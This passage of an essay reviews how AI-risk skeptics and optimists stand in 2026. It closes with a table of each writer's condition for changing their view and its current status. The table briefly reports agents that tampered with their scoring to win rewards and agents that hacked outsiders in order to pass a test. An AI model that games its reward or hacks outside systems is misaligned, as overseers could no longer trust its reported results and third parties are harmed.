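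Cowen's position in 2026 was much the same as in 2023, that AI is coming anyway and those who fear it should test their forecasts in the market. Pinker published the longest version of his case in November, after models had passed tests of counting and common sense that he had doubted they could pass. He can say that his argument now depends on motives and the need for physical experiments, and no model's performance has refuted it. But because his earlier doubts proved wrong, readers can reasonably ask him for a new prediction.

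A few people have become more optimistic, at least on some questions. Ball had grown more hopeful about alignment by the end of 2023. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom is much more favorable to an early launch of superintelligence than his early work would suggest. This is mainly a change of emphasis about policy, and he does not claim that the danger has gone away.

The table gives each writer's condition, or the one that their argument implies.

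| Writer | Condition | What would count as evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Stated: AI might master nanotechnology almost at once | An AI makes decades of progress in a laboratory science within weeks | Not met |
| Ball | Stated: autonomous AI companies beat human competition | Their share of sales keeps rising | Still hypothetical when he raised it in October |
| Cowen | Stated: markets react to the danger, or someone produces a testable model of it | Prices move in a way that inflation and war can't explain, or a model correctly predicts AI failures | Bond yields have risen, mostly because of inflation; existing models take the risk as an input |
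| Buterin | Stated: liability proves too weak | Companies that face full liability still take large risks | Untested, because no government has imposed it |
| Andreessen | Stated, for his opponents: a testable hypothesis | Agents rewarded for high scores tamper with the scoring | Happened in July; his own claim that AI is not alive can't fail such a test |
| Hanson | Implied: one project outruns everyone else | The leader's advantage grows month after month | Not met; the leading companies are still close together |
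| Pinker | Implied: machines seek power that nobody designed them to seek | Systems keep gaining control that their tasks don't require | Disputed; the agents hacked outsiders, but to pass a test |
| Crawford | Implied: safety stops keeping up with capability | The same failures recur after engineers have studied them | Too early to tell |
| Erdil | Implied: automation arrives long before 2040 | AI in 2027 does far more than beat video games and fold laundry | Due by the end of 2027 |
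| Patel | Implied: AI research turns out to be hard to automate | Companies still depend on human researchers in 2029 | Too early to tell |
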